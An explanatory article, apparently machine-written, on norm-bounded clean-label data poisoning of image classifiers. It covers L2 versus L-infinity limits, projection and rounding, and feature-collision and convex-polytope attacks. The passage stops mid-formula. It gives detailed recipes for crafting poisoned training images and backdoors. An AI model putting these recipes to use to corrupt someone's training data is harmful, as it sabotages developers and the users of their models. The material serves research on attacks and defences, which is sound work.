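# Norm-bounded clean-label data poisoning: keeping poisoned training images close to clean ones in L2 or L-infinity distance

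## What a clean-label poison is and why its distance from a clean image is limited

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly alters some of those examples but leaves each one with a label that a person would still call correct. For example, an altered photograph of a frog keeps the label "frog", but a model that trains on it learns an error the attacker chose. These attacks usually also keep each altered image within a fixed distance of its clean original. Researchers mostly measure that distance with the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm.

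The models under attack are nearly always image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fish". Developers gather a large set of labeled images, the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the classifier on images kept out of training and put it to use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning in the training stage. The attacker inserts or modifies some training examples and need not touch the finished model.

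### One poison from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how they could do this without access to the developers' systems. The attacker leaves the fish photograph, called the target image, unchanged. They make small changes to the pixels of an ordinary dog photograph, called the base image, so that the classifier's internal representation of it resembles that of the fish photograph. They then put the altered photograph on a website and wait for the developers to collect it as training data.

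A bot that collects training images from the web picks up the poisoned image along with thousands of others. A human labeller sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". When the developers train on this unusual dog image, the classifier shifts its boundary between dogs and fish to fit it, which can put the fish photograph on the wrong side. Accuracy on other images barely changes, so the usual check on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem.

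Poisoned data can also reach a training set by routes other than the web. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a retailer who wanted a competitor's messages marked as spam could get training data into a company's spam filter by emailing its employees. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's emails, so it cannot use the better-known kind of attack, in which someone alters the input at the moment of use.

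### Why not just use wrong labels

An attacker who controls the labels has a much easier job, because they can add a copy of the fish photograph labelled "dog" and let the classifier memorise it. Wrong-label poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, cites a group of extremists who tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

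The weakness of such an example is that anyone who looks at it can see that the label is wrong. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested how easily these examples can be found. They used the BadNets attack, published by Gu and colleagues in 2017, which stamps a small pattern on some training images and relabels them as a class the attacker chooses. They added 100 such images to a training set, scored every image in the set with a separate classifier trained on 1,024 clean images, and inspected the 300 whose labels the classifier rated least probable. More than 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among them, and were plainly mislabelled.

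Turner and colleagues found that the attack almost stopped working when they stamped the pattern only on images that already belonged to the chosen class, so that every label was true. Even when they stamped a quarter of the chosen class, the success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes. They argue that an airplane with a small mark in the corner is still easy to recognise as an airplane, so the classifier can learn to label it correctly without relying on the mark.

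Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder, and small changes to the pixels have to make up for that. If the changes were unlimited, an attacker could simply alter a picture of a dog until it showed a fish, and the label "dog" would then be as wrong as if someone had flipped it. The limit on distance prevents this.

### What attackers want

Three goals recur in the literature, and the same radius can be generous for one and tight for another.

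In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to give one or a few test images a particular wrong label, as with the fish. The attacker must choose the target in advance, and the attack generally doesn't affect other images. Its success rate is the share of repeated trials in which the trained classifier gives the target the intended label.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the classifier to associate a trigger, such as a few pixels forming an X in a corner, with a class of their choice. The classifier should then assign that class to any image that carries the trigger and behave normally on images without it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the success rate as the probability that a test image with the trigger receives the attacker's label. Besides poisoning the training data, the attacker must be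 able to put the trigger on an image when the classifier is used.

Availability attacks aim to ruin a model's overall accuracy. This seems the least promising of the goals against a careful developer, since any test will reveal that the classifier is bad. Some data owners, however, want models trained on their data to be bad. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of a company that perturbs every frame of its dash-cam footage before publishing it for research, so that anyone who trains on it without a licence gets a poor model. Researchers call such a dataset unlearnable.

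### What attackers know and how much they may change

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or none of this and can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues treat the white-box case as a worst-case test and the black-box case as the more practical one. Much work falls in between. Shafahi and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker knows the model and its weights but not the other training images, reasoning that many developers start from the same few publicly available networks.

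Cinà and colleagues report that attackers in black-box poisoning mostly train their own surrogate model on similar data, build poisons that work against it, and hope that the poisons transfer to the real model. The survey also distinguishes attackers who have the test images they want misclassified from those who don't, a detail that papers often leave unstated. A poison tailored to one photograph of a fish may well fail on a different photograph of the same fish.

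Two budgets determine the attacker's strength. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, call them the poison budget, the number of training images the attacker may alter, and the perturbation budget, how much the attacker may alter each one. A success rate means little without both figures. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) formalises a trade-off between similar budgets for backdoors in general, in a simplified mathematical setting where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. Its "budget curve" gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate for each fraction of poisoned data.

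### Measuring the change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in this research, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all. Each value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation, written δ, is the poison minus its base image, value by value.

Take an image with only four values:

| | value 1 | value 2 | value 3 | value 4 |
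|---|---|---|---|---|
| base image | 100 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| poison | 103 | 150 | 196 | 50 |
| perturbation δ | 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The L2 norm measures total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here the squares are 9, 0, 16 and 0, which sum to 25, so the L2 norm is 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign, which here is 4. Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which divides both norms by 255, giving an L2 norm of about 0.020 and an L-infinity norm of 4/255, or about 0.016.

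The radius, written ε for L-infinity and R for L2, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. The poison in the table is allowed at ε = 8/255 but not at ε = 2/255, because the third value has moved by more than 2/255 and the two unchanged values don't offset that.

The whole constraint fits on two lines. For every image xᵢ with label yᵢ that the attacker poisons,

poisoned image = xᵢ + δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ radius

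poisoned label = yᵢ

and δᵢ = 0 for every image outside the poison budget. De Gaspari and colleagues set the attacker's task on top of this as one optimisation problem wrapped around another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit the poisoned data. In the outer problem the attacker searches for perturbations such that the weights that come out of training give the target image the label of the base images.

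*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses a slightly wider scheme, with one limit on changes to inputs and another on changes to labels. Clean-label poisoning is the case where the label limit is zero, and label flipping is the case where the input limit is zero. In this scheme, "clean-label" means only that the recorded label has not changed, which does not guarantee that the label still fits the picture.

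### The norm as a stand-in for human judgement

Neither formula refers to what a picture shows. Under De Gaspari and colleagues' definition, an altered photograph of a boat is a clean-label poison if a human observer would still label it a boat, but their mathematics includes only a norm and a radius. The algebra doesn't prove that a person would give the same label to any image within the radius, so this is an assumption.

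Papers still commonly bound the perturbation to keep it imperceptible. Zhu and colleagues cap the L-infinity norm of each perturbation "to preserve imperceptibility", and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) caps a backdoor trigger in the same way for the same stated reason. Imperceptibility is a stricter requirement than an unchanged label. Turner and colleagues require only that the label look plausible, and accept that a reviewer may find a poison odd or of low quality, since ordinary datasets contain many poor images. The same bound therefore serves two standards, and papers do not always make clear which one they need.

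Turner and colleagues perturbed an image of an airplane under L-infinity radii of 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale, and under three L2 radii. Larger radii made the attack stronger but the original label less plausible, so choosing a radius means balancing the two.

The assumption can fail in both directions. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along every sharp edge a great deal, so both norms can be large, yet no one would relabel the image. A small norm guarantees little if the base image was already ambiguous, and attackers have a reason to choose such images. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found that ambiguous or mislabelled training images make especially effective bases, because the classifier's predictions on them are less confident and they influence its weights more. One of their examples contains both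 a dog and a fish. Only experiments with viewers can show how often people notice changes of a given size.

### Where the idea came from

Poisoning by small changes to the input predates the term "clean-label". In 2012 Biggio and colleagues poisoned a simpler kind of classifier that sorted handwritten digits, but according to Koh and Liang, the changes had to be plainly visible to work. Koh and Liang believed theirs was the first attack to use visually indistinguishable training images against an otherwise accurate neural network. They took a network that others had already trained and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, which is known as transfer learning. The clean classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. Koh and Liang then attacked each of those 591 separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of them, altering two flipped 77%,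 and altering ten flipped all but one.

Each poison had to share the 8-bit representation of its base image, meaning that its pixel values rounded to the same whole numbers from 0 to 255. Taken literally, this means that an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the difference, so the experiment is better evidence about how sensitive training can be than about what someone could leave on a website. Measured by L2 distance in pixels, the images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the network's final feature layer, the same images moved by about as much as that average distance, and norm-bounded attacks depend on this amplification.

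Shafahi and colleagues named the clean-label setting a year later. On the same dogs and fish, they reported success in every trial with one poison. Their main method used a penalty that grows with distance from the base image, but it set no maximum distance. De Gaspari and colleagues note that in practice such a penalty does not guarantee a clean label, and that an L-infinity limit is preferable.

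### Why the evidence is mostly about images

Poisoning research began in computer security, with attacks on systems that generate computer worm signatures in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Correct labels are a natural assumption there too, because an attacker can submit a file to a malware database but antivirus tools label it. But Cinà and colleagues find that the vast majority of the literature concerns image classifiers, and Vassilev and colleagues report that all but one of the targeted clean-label attacks they review had been tested only on image data.

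For images, a small norm is at least a reasonable first guess at "looks the same", but most other kinds of data have no equally convenient measure. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can calculate which small change to each value helps most and apply it directly. Text consists of discrete words, so there is nothing 1% of the way from "good" to "bad", and swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Similarly, changing one byte of a program file may stop it from running.

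## How the L2 and L-infinity limits differ and how each is enforced

An L-infinity limit of ε lets an attacker change any pixel value by up to ε, even if all the others also change by ε. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes across the whole image, so the attacker can make small changes to thousands of values or concentrate almost all of the change in a few.

Most published poisons use an L-infinity limit, which De Gaspari and colleagues call the typical choice. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested a defence against seven attacks in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (2024). They had to write L2 versions of many of the attacks, because most existing attacks either had no L2 limit or set no limit at all.

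### A cube and a ball

If an image had only two pixel values, each perturbation would be a point on a plane, with the base image at the centre. An L-infinity limit allows the points inside a square that runs from −ε to ε in each direction, and an L2 limit allows the points inside a circle of radius R. With three values, the square becomes a cube and the circle becomes a ball. Mathematicians also use the names "cube" and "ball" when there are thousands of values.

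The points of the cube farthest from its centre are the corners, where every value has moved by exactly ε. If d is the number of pixel values, the L2 norm of a corner is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √(d·ε²) = ε√d

The smallest ball that holds the whole cube therefore has radius R = ε√d, and this is the usual way to match the two kinds of limit. Hong and colleagues needed the conversion because their defence comes with a proof about L2 perturbations, while most of the attacks they wanted to cover have L-infinity limits. They worked it out for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The same formula covers photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks:

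| image size | values (d) | √d | R matching ε = 8/255 | R matching ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388.0 | 12.2 | 24.3 |

An L2 radius therefore means little without the image size. Spread evenly, R = 3.48 changes every value by 16/255 in the smaller image but only about 2.3/255 in the larger one. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) generalize the rule to norms of order p (2 for L2), with the radius growing as d^(1/p). They show that this scaling keeps the average ratio of image to perturbation constant across norms and image sizes. They suggest it could correspond to a fixed threshold of human perception, but leave the search for a norm that accurately reflects perception to others.

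At matched radii, the L2 ball touches the L-infinity cube only at the cube's corners, and elsewhere it allows changes that the L-infinity limit forbids. The L-infinity limit caps the largest change at ε. The L2 limit caps the root-mean-square change at ε, so some values can change a lot if the rest change little. With R = 3.48 on a 32-by-32 image, the attacker can move 12 values all the way from 0 to 1, because each such move adds 1 to the sum of squares and √12 is about 3.46. At three values per pixel, that is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, provided that the attacker changes nothing else. The matching L-infinity limit would let none of those values move by more than 16/255, or about 6% of the range. On a 224-by-224 image, the matched L2 radius of 24.3 is enough to put a solid white square of 14 by 14 pixels on a black background.

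With 3,072 values, almost every perturbation in the L2 ball, measured by volume, would break the matching L-infinity limit in at least one value. A square fills 64% of the circle through its corners, and a cube fills 37% of the ball through its corners. With 3,072 values, the share is less than one part in 10⁹⁰⁰.

### Clipping and rescaling

Attackers usually build a perturbation in many small steps, each changing the pixels in a direction that helps the attack. If a step takes the perturbation over the limit, the attacker projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation, before taking the next step.

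*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard formulas for replacing an image that exceeds an L2 or L-infinity limit with the nearest image within that limit. "Nearest" is measured in L2 distance for both limits. The paper covers attacks that alter images given to a trained model, but the geometry is the same for training images.

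For an L-infinity limit, the attacker clips each value separately:

δⱼ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δⱼ))

This gives the nearest allowed point because the squared distance is a sum with one term per value, and clipping makes every term as small as it can be. For an L2 limit, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by one number:

δ ← R·δ / max(R, ‖δ‖₂)

If the norm is at most R, the fraction equals 1 and the perturbation stays the same. If the norm is larger, rescaling moves the poisoned image straight towards the base image until the perturbation's norm is R. No allowed point is nearer, because reducing the norm from ‖δ‖₂ to R requires a move of at least ‖δ‖₂ − R, which is exactly how far the rescaling moves the image.

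The earlier four-value perturbation, (3, 0, −4, 0) on the 0–255 scale, has an L2 norm of 5. If ε is 2, the matched L2 radius is 2 × √4 = 4. Clipping to the L-infinity limit gives (2, 0, −2, 0). Rescaling to the L2 limit multiplies the perturbation by 4/5 and gives (2.4, 0, −3.2, 0), which exceeds the L-infinity limit.

Clipping has also changed the pattern. The third value originally moved by a third more than the first, and now they move by the same amount. This is harmless for most attacks, because the next step starts from the clipped perturbation and can compensate. It matters when the attack depends on the pattern. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes unlearnable data whose perturbations follow a fixed rule that determines each value from its neighbours. A few of these values can be large, which is why its experiments started with an L2 limit. Clipping them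 would break the rule, and the paper reports that how such a perturbation is fitted within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 affects how well it works. Shrinking the whole perturbation until its largest value fits would keep the pattern but also shrink all the small values.

A typical loop reaches the boundary early. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, Maini and colleagues took 40 steps for L-infinity and 50 for L2, each one-tenth the size of the radius. Ten steps in a constant direction would reach the limit, so much of the search can take place along the boundary, with a projection after each step. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, use the same loop to poison networks trained from scratch. They start from a random perturbation inside the L-infinity limit and project after every step. They repeat the search from several random starts and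 keep the set of poisons that scores best on their objective.

### A penalty sets no maximum

Shafahi and colleagues used a penalty in place of a limit. If b is the base image, t the target image and f(x) the network's internal representation of an image x, they looked for the image that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

The first term rewards resemblance to the target inside the network. The second is the penalty, and β sets its strength. The algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the first term and a step that pulls the image back towards the base. If x̂ is the image after the first of these steps and λ is the step size, the pull back is

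x ← (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

Subtracting b from both sides gives δ ← δ̂ / (1 + λβ), where δ̂ is the perturbation before the pull. The penalty divides large and small perturbations alike by the same number.

With λβ = 0.25, the penalty step shrinks the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) to (2.4, 0, −3.2, 0), the same result as rescaling to R = 4. The results match only because of the numbers chosen. The penalty step would reduce a perturbation of norm 50 to norm 40, while projection would reduce it to norm 4. The penalty step would also shrink a perturbation of norm 1 to norm 0.8, even though it was already within the radius, and projection would leave it unchanged.

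The poison stops changing when the pull towards the target balances the pull towards the base. Its distance from the base then equals the length of the first term's gradient divided by β. That gradient varies between image pairs, so the same β can change one poison faintly and another heavily. An attacker could search for a β that gives a chosen distance, but would have to do so separately for each poison. Shafahi and colleagues instead tuned β until the poison looked realistic.

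Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argue that the name "clean-label" is hard to justify for an attack with no bound. When they re-created Shafahi and colleagues' attack, which uses a penalty instead of a hard limit, one poisoned image of a cat became unrecognisable. They also point out that a later attack with a hard L-infinity limit had been compared against this penalty version, so the comparison was unequal. For their own benchmark, they replaced the penalty with projection onto the L-infinity cube after each step. Shafahi and colleagues had already tried this in their supplement, with a limit of 2/255, and the attack on dogs and fish still succeeded every time.

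A hard limit seems clearly better for comparing attacks, since the reader then knows the largest change any poison could contain. A penalty doesn't necessarily make worse poisons, though, because an attacker who inspects every image by eye and throws away the bad ones may not care about the maximum.

### Valid pixels and whole numbers

Attackers also clip the finished image to keep its pixel values in the valid range of 0 to 1. For example, a base value of 250/255 can rise by only 5/255, even when ε is 16/255. This second clipping only moves values back towards the base image, so it cannot push the perturbation over either limit, but under L2 it can leave part of the radius unused.

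The example of the four white pixels works only if those pixels were black to begin with, because values must stay within the valid range. A mid-grey value can move by only half the range in either direction. Such a change adds a quarter as much to the sum of squares as a full-range change, so R = 3.48 would allow 48 of them.

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but the optimisation works with fractions. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which covers attacks against finished models, describes the common solution of ignoring this during the search and then rounding each value to the nearest whole number. Rounding slightly weakens the attack. This rarely affects whether an attack succeeds when pixel values change by 10% of their range, but the paper's own attacks make much smaller changes, so the effect is too large to ignore. Where necessary, its method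 restores the attack's strength by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time.

Rounding won't break an L-infinity limit that is a whole number of steps, such as 8/255, because a value that has moved by at most 8 steps will still have moved by at most 8 after rounding. But Schwarzschild and colleagues list one attack with a limit of 25.5/255, where a change of 25.5 steps could round up to 26 and break the limit.

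*Walking on the Edge* (2019) calculates that rounding raises the L2 norm on average when the perturbation is large compared with one rounding step, and can lower it when the perturbation is very small. The increase hardly matters at the usual poisoning radii. If rounding errors are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, the errors across 3,072 values have a combined L2 norm of about 16 steps, or 0.06, which would raise a perturbation's norm from 3.48 to about 3.481.

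Rounding can greatly change very small perturbations. If every value has moved by 0.4 of a step, rounding erases the whole perturbation. If every value has moved by 0.6 of a step, rounding makes each change a full step, and the L2 norm increases from 0.13 to 0.22. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues that researchers should measure distances between whole-number images for this reason. This seems right for poisoning, since the developers train on the saved file, which contains only whole numbers.

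### Which perturbation each norm rewards

The shape of the allowed region also influences what a good poison looks like. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's objective, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the objective improves as that value rises. For small changes, the improvement is approximately

gain ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Geiping and colleagues consider the gradient of the true objective intractable for deep networks because that objective depends on an entire training run. In practice, g is therefore usually the gradient of a simpler substitute, but the calculation is the same.

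Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can choose the change to each value independently. The attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction helps, so value j contributes ε|gⱼ|. The total gain is ε times the L1 norm of g, the sum of its entries' absolute values. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) finds the same worst case in a proof about defences, with every coordinate changing by the full permitted amount.

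Under an L2 limit, changing one value leaves less allowance for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most ‖g‖₂·‖δ‖₂, and therefore at most R‖g‖₂. The attacker reaches this maximum by making δ proportional to g, so the values that matter most change most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive both results from one general rule. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the error of each recipe shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius reduces the error to about a quarter.

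Take an image with four values, ε = 1 and the matched radius R = 2:

| gradient g | best δ under L-infinity | gain | best δ under L2 | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (2, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | (1.63, 0.82, 0.82, 0) | 4.90 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 8 |

All three gradients have an L1 norm of 4, so the L-infinity attacker gains the same from each. The L2 attacker gains no more than the L-infinity attacker when all the values matter equally, but twice as much when only one matters. In the last row, the L-infinity attacker can't transfer its unused allowance on three values to the fourth.

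In general, the L2 gain exceeds the L-infinity gain by a factor of √d·‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁, which lies between 1 and √d. For a 32-by-32 image the upper limit is 55, but the factor would reach it only if the gradient had a single non-zero entry. If the entries of g followed a bell curve centred on zero, the factor would be only about 1.25. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly point out that when the entries have roughly similar sizes, matched radii yield gains of the same order under every norm they consider.

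The L-infinity recipe also shows how changes too small to matter individually can add up. Suppose all 3,072 entries of g equal 1 and every value moves by 8/255. If all the changes point in the helpful direction, the gain is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If a coin toss decides each direction, most of the changes cancel and the typical gain or loss is about 1.7. An attacker's pattern can therefore have the same L-infinity and L2 norms as random noise but about 55 times the effect.

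The two kinds of poison therefore tend to look different. The L-infinity recipe produces a faint texture over nearly the whole image, because it moves even values with tiny gradients by the full ε. The L2 recipe barely changes regions with small gradients and concentrates on the rest, which may or may not be easier to see. Real attacks take many steps and compute a new gradient at each, so they only approximate these patterns. Geiping and colleagues modify the sign method by running Adam, a standard optimiser, and using only the sign of each update it computes.

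### Why the best L2 poison cannot be weaker

The advantage of L2 at matched radii doesn't depend on the linear approximation. Take any perturbation that the L-infinity limit allows. Every |δⱼ| is at most ε, so every δⱼ² is at most ε², and

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d² ≤ d·ε² = R²

The L2 limit therefore allows every poison that the L-infinity limit allows, along with many others, so the best poison under the L2 limit is at least as good as the best under the L-infinity limit. This holds for any objective, including the true success rate after training. It also holds when pixels must be valid whole numbers, because that restriction removes the same images from both sets.

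The argument holds only when the radii match, and often they don't. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues set ε = 0.03 and R = 0.5, but the matching L2 radius would be about 1.66. Neither region contains the other, because the ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, far outside the cube, and the cube's corners are more than three times as far from the center as the ball's surface. The geometry alone therefore doesn't determine which attacker is stronger.

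The argument also concerns the best poison that exists, which an attacker's search may not find. Hong and colleagues report that L2 attacks with R = 3.48 were often less successful than L-infinity attacks with 16/255, even though the L2 ball contained every poison the L-infinity attacks had found. The weaker results must therefore come from the search or from the stand-in objective that guided it. To get comparable results, mainly in transfer learning, the researchers raised the L2 radius to 6.43, which matches an L-infinity limit of about 30/255.

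## Poisons that imitate a target image inside the network

An attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run to know exactly how changing one training image will affect a network. Most early clean-label attacks solved an easier problem. They took an already trained network and searched for, for example, an image that looks like a dog to a person but produces almost the same internal activations as a particular image of a fish. Shafahi and colleagues (2018) called this a feature collision. *MetaPoison* (2020), which proposed a different method, still described it as the dominant approach.

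### The two steps of a feature collision

Let f(x) be the activations just before the network's final layer when the input is x. In InceptionV3, the image classifier in Shafahi and colleagues' main experiment, f(x) is a list of 2,048 numbers. As before, the attacker minimises the squared distance between the poison's activations and those of the target image t, plus β times the poison's squared pixel distance from the base image b.

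The search starts at the base image. Each iteration takes a gradient-descent step of size λ towards the target's activations, then applies the penalty step, which divides the offset from the base by 1 + λβ. Earlier changes therefore shrink at every iteration. If λβ is 0.01, a change loses half its size in about 70 iterations unless later gradient steps renew it. As a result, the finished poison differs from the base mostly by changes that were still helping near the end of the search.

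Shafahi and colleagues scaled β by the inverse square of the base image's dimension. If each pixel value changes by the same amount, the squared distance ‖x − b‖₂² grows only in proportion to the number of pixel values. The penalty on a given change per pixel is therefore weaker in a large image than in a small one, which is another reason not to treat a penalty as a fixed limit on distance.

### One poisoned image, 1,099 targets

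For the dog-versus-fish test, Shafahi and colleagues kept all of InceptionV3's layers fixed except the last, which they trained on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They did this 1,099 times, with a different test image as the target each time. The network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

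The test also never failed with an L-infinity limit of 2/255, and this version is the better evidence that nearly invisible changes are enough.

A little algebra explains why the attack works so well here. With two classes, the last layer computes a score s(x) = w·f(x) + c and answers "dog" if the score is positive. Training can change w and c but not f. If p is the poison, then

s(t) = s(p) − w·(f(p) − f(t)) ≥ s(p) − ‖w‖₂·‖f(p) − f(t)‖₂

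Before training on the poison, both the poison and the target lie on the fish side of the decision boundary. Training rotates the boundary to put the poison on the dog side. The target ends up there too if it is closer to the poison in feature space than the poison is to the rotated boundary. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees, most of it during the first pass through the training data.

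The argument holds only if training fits the poison, which was almost certain in this experiment. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could label every image correctly as long as none were duplicates. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. Their follow-up with cats as a third class also succeeded on all 100 targets, but it had 2,700 images and three times as many weights as the first experiment. If a developer had far more images than weights, the classifier might misclassify the poison, and the target would then probably keep its correct label.

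### Why one poison fails when every layer trains

Developers often retrain the whole network instead of just the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case with a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, already trained on CIFAR-10. They trained it further on the clean data plus one poisoned frog image whose features inside the network were close to those of a target airplane image.

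Before retraining, the frog and airplane images overlapped in feature space. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary had not moved. The overlap had relied on flaws in the early layers, which let slight pixel changes make a frog resemble an airplane inside the network. Training on that image with the label "frog" corrected the flaws, so a single clean-label poison can end up protecting the network from the method that produced it. Developers do much the same on purpose in adversarial training, a defence that adds perturbed images with correct labels to make a network more robust.

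The remedy was to put something of the target into the poison that retraining could not easily remove. Before the search, Shafahi and colleagues blended each base image with a faint copy of the target:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b, with γ = 0.3

They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. The network would now need features that distinguish the target from 50 varied images that each contain a trace of it. A network of this size often failed to learn such features, and retraining moved the target into the poisons' class. The boundary still turned by only fractions of a degree, so the attack worked differently than in the dog-versus-fish test.

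With 50 poisons, about 60% of attempts to get a bird labelled as a dog succeeded, with a standard error of about nine percentage points over 30 trials. Poisoned frogs worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Shafahi and colleagues left out each ingredient in turn for one airplane, and the attack failed without the blending, without the feature-collision search, and when all the poisons came from one base image.

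### How far the blending moves a pixel

Blending changes pixel value j by γ(tⱼ − bⱼ). Where one image is black and the other white, the values differ by 255 levels, so blending alone with γ = 0.3 can change a value by up to 76 levels. That is 38 times the limit that was enough for dogs and fish, and more than nine times the common limit of 8/255.

Few pixels will reach that maximum, but the typical change is also large. If the target and the base differ by 60 levels at every pixel value, the blend moves each value by 18 levels. In a 32-by-32 image, that gives an L2 distance of 55.4 × 18/255, or about 3.9, which exceeds the 3.48 possible under an L-infinity limit of 16/255. To guarantee that blending any two images stays within 8/255, an attacker would have to lower the opacity from 30% to about 3%.

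The penalty doesn't include the change made by blending, because the blending formula overwrites b and the second term of the objective then measures distance from the blended image instead of the original photograph. A poison can therefore have a very small penalty and still be far from every clean image in the dataset.

These poisons may well be "clean-label", since a frog with a faint airplane over it can still be recognisable as a frog. Shafahi and colleagues judged that the overlay is often hard to recognise at 30% opacity and noticeable at 50%, and acknowledged that some of the frogs made for airplane targets don't look clean. The 60% success rate is not evidence about small-norm poisons, and citing it beside the 2/255 result as if both described the same attack is misleading. The paper also suggests painting the target airplane into the sky behind a frog, which would keep the label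 plausible at a very large L-infinity distance.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also works less well when the attacker doesn't know the developers' network. An attacker can build poisons that collide with the target in several surrogate networks at once and hope that they also collide in the developers' network. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, argue that this puts too many constraints on each poison, because hundreds or thousands of activations have to match the target's in every surrogate. The search often meets these constraints by adding visible parts of the target to the poison image. In one of their examples, a fish's tail appeared in a photograph of a hook. Even then, the poison may not collide with the target in a network outside the surrogate set.

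Their alternative, Convex Polytope, uses several poisons together. It requires only that the target's features be a weighted average of the poisons' features, with no negative weights. The set of all such averages is called a convex polytope. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as its corners.

Suppose the last layer gives every poison pⱼ a positive score for "ship". If f(t) = Σⱼ aⱼf(pⱼ), where the weights aⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1, then

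s(t) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(pⱼ) > 0

so the target is a ship too, however far it lies from each individual poison. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier will label every poison "ship" and the target something else. Surrounding the target is therefore the weakest condition that guarantees success against every last layer that fits the poisons.

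For k poisons and m surrogate networks f₁ to fₘ, the attack solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖₂² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖₂²

subject to aᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1 and ‖pⱼ − bⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε

Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖₂² stops networks with large activations from dominating the sum. In each iteration, the algorithm finds the best weights for every surrogate, moves the poisons' pixels by one gradient step, and clips them to the L-infinity limit. It also switches off randomly chosen neurons in the surrogates at each iteration, which imitates a larger collection of networks without using more memory.

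### Centring on the target

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this objective reaches zero as soon as the target crosses into the polytope. Nothing then pushes it further in, so it tends to stay near the edge, and a slightly different network may put it outside. Their attack fixes every weight at 1/k and minimises

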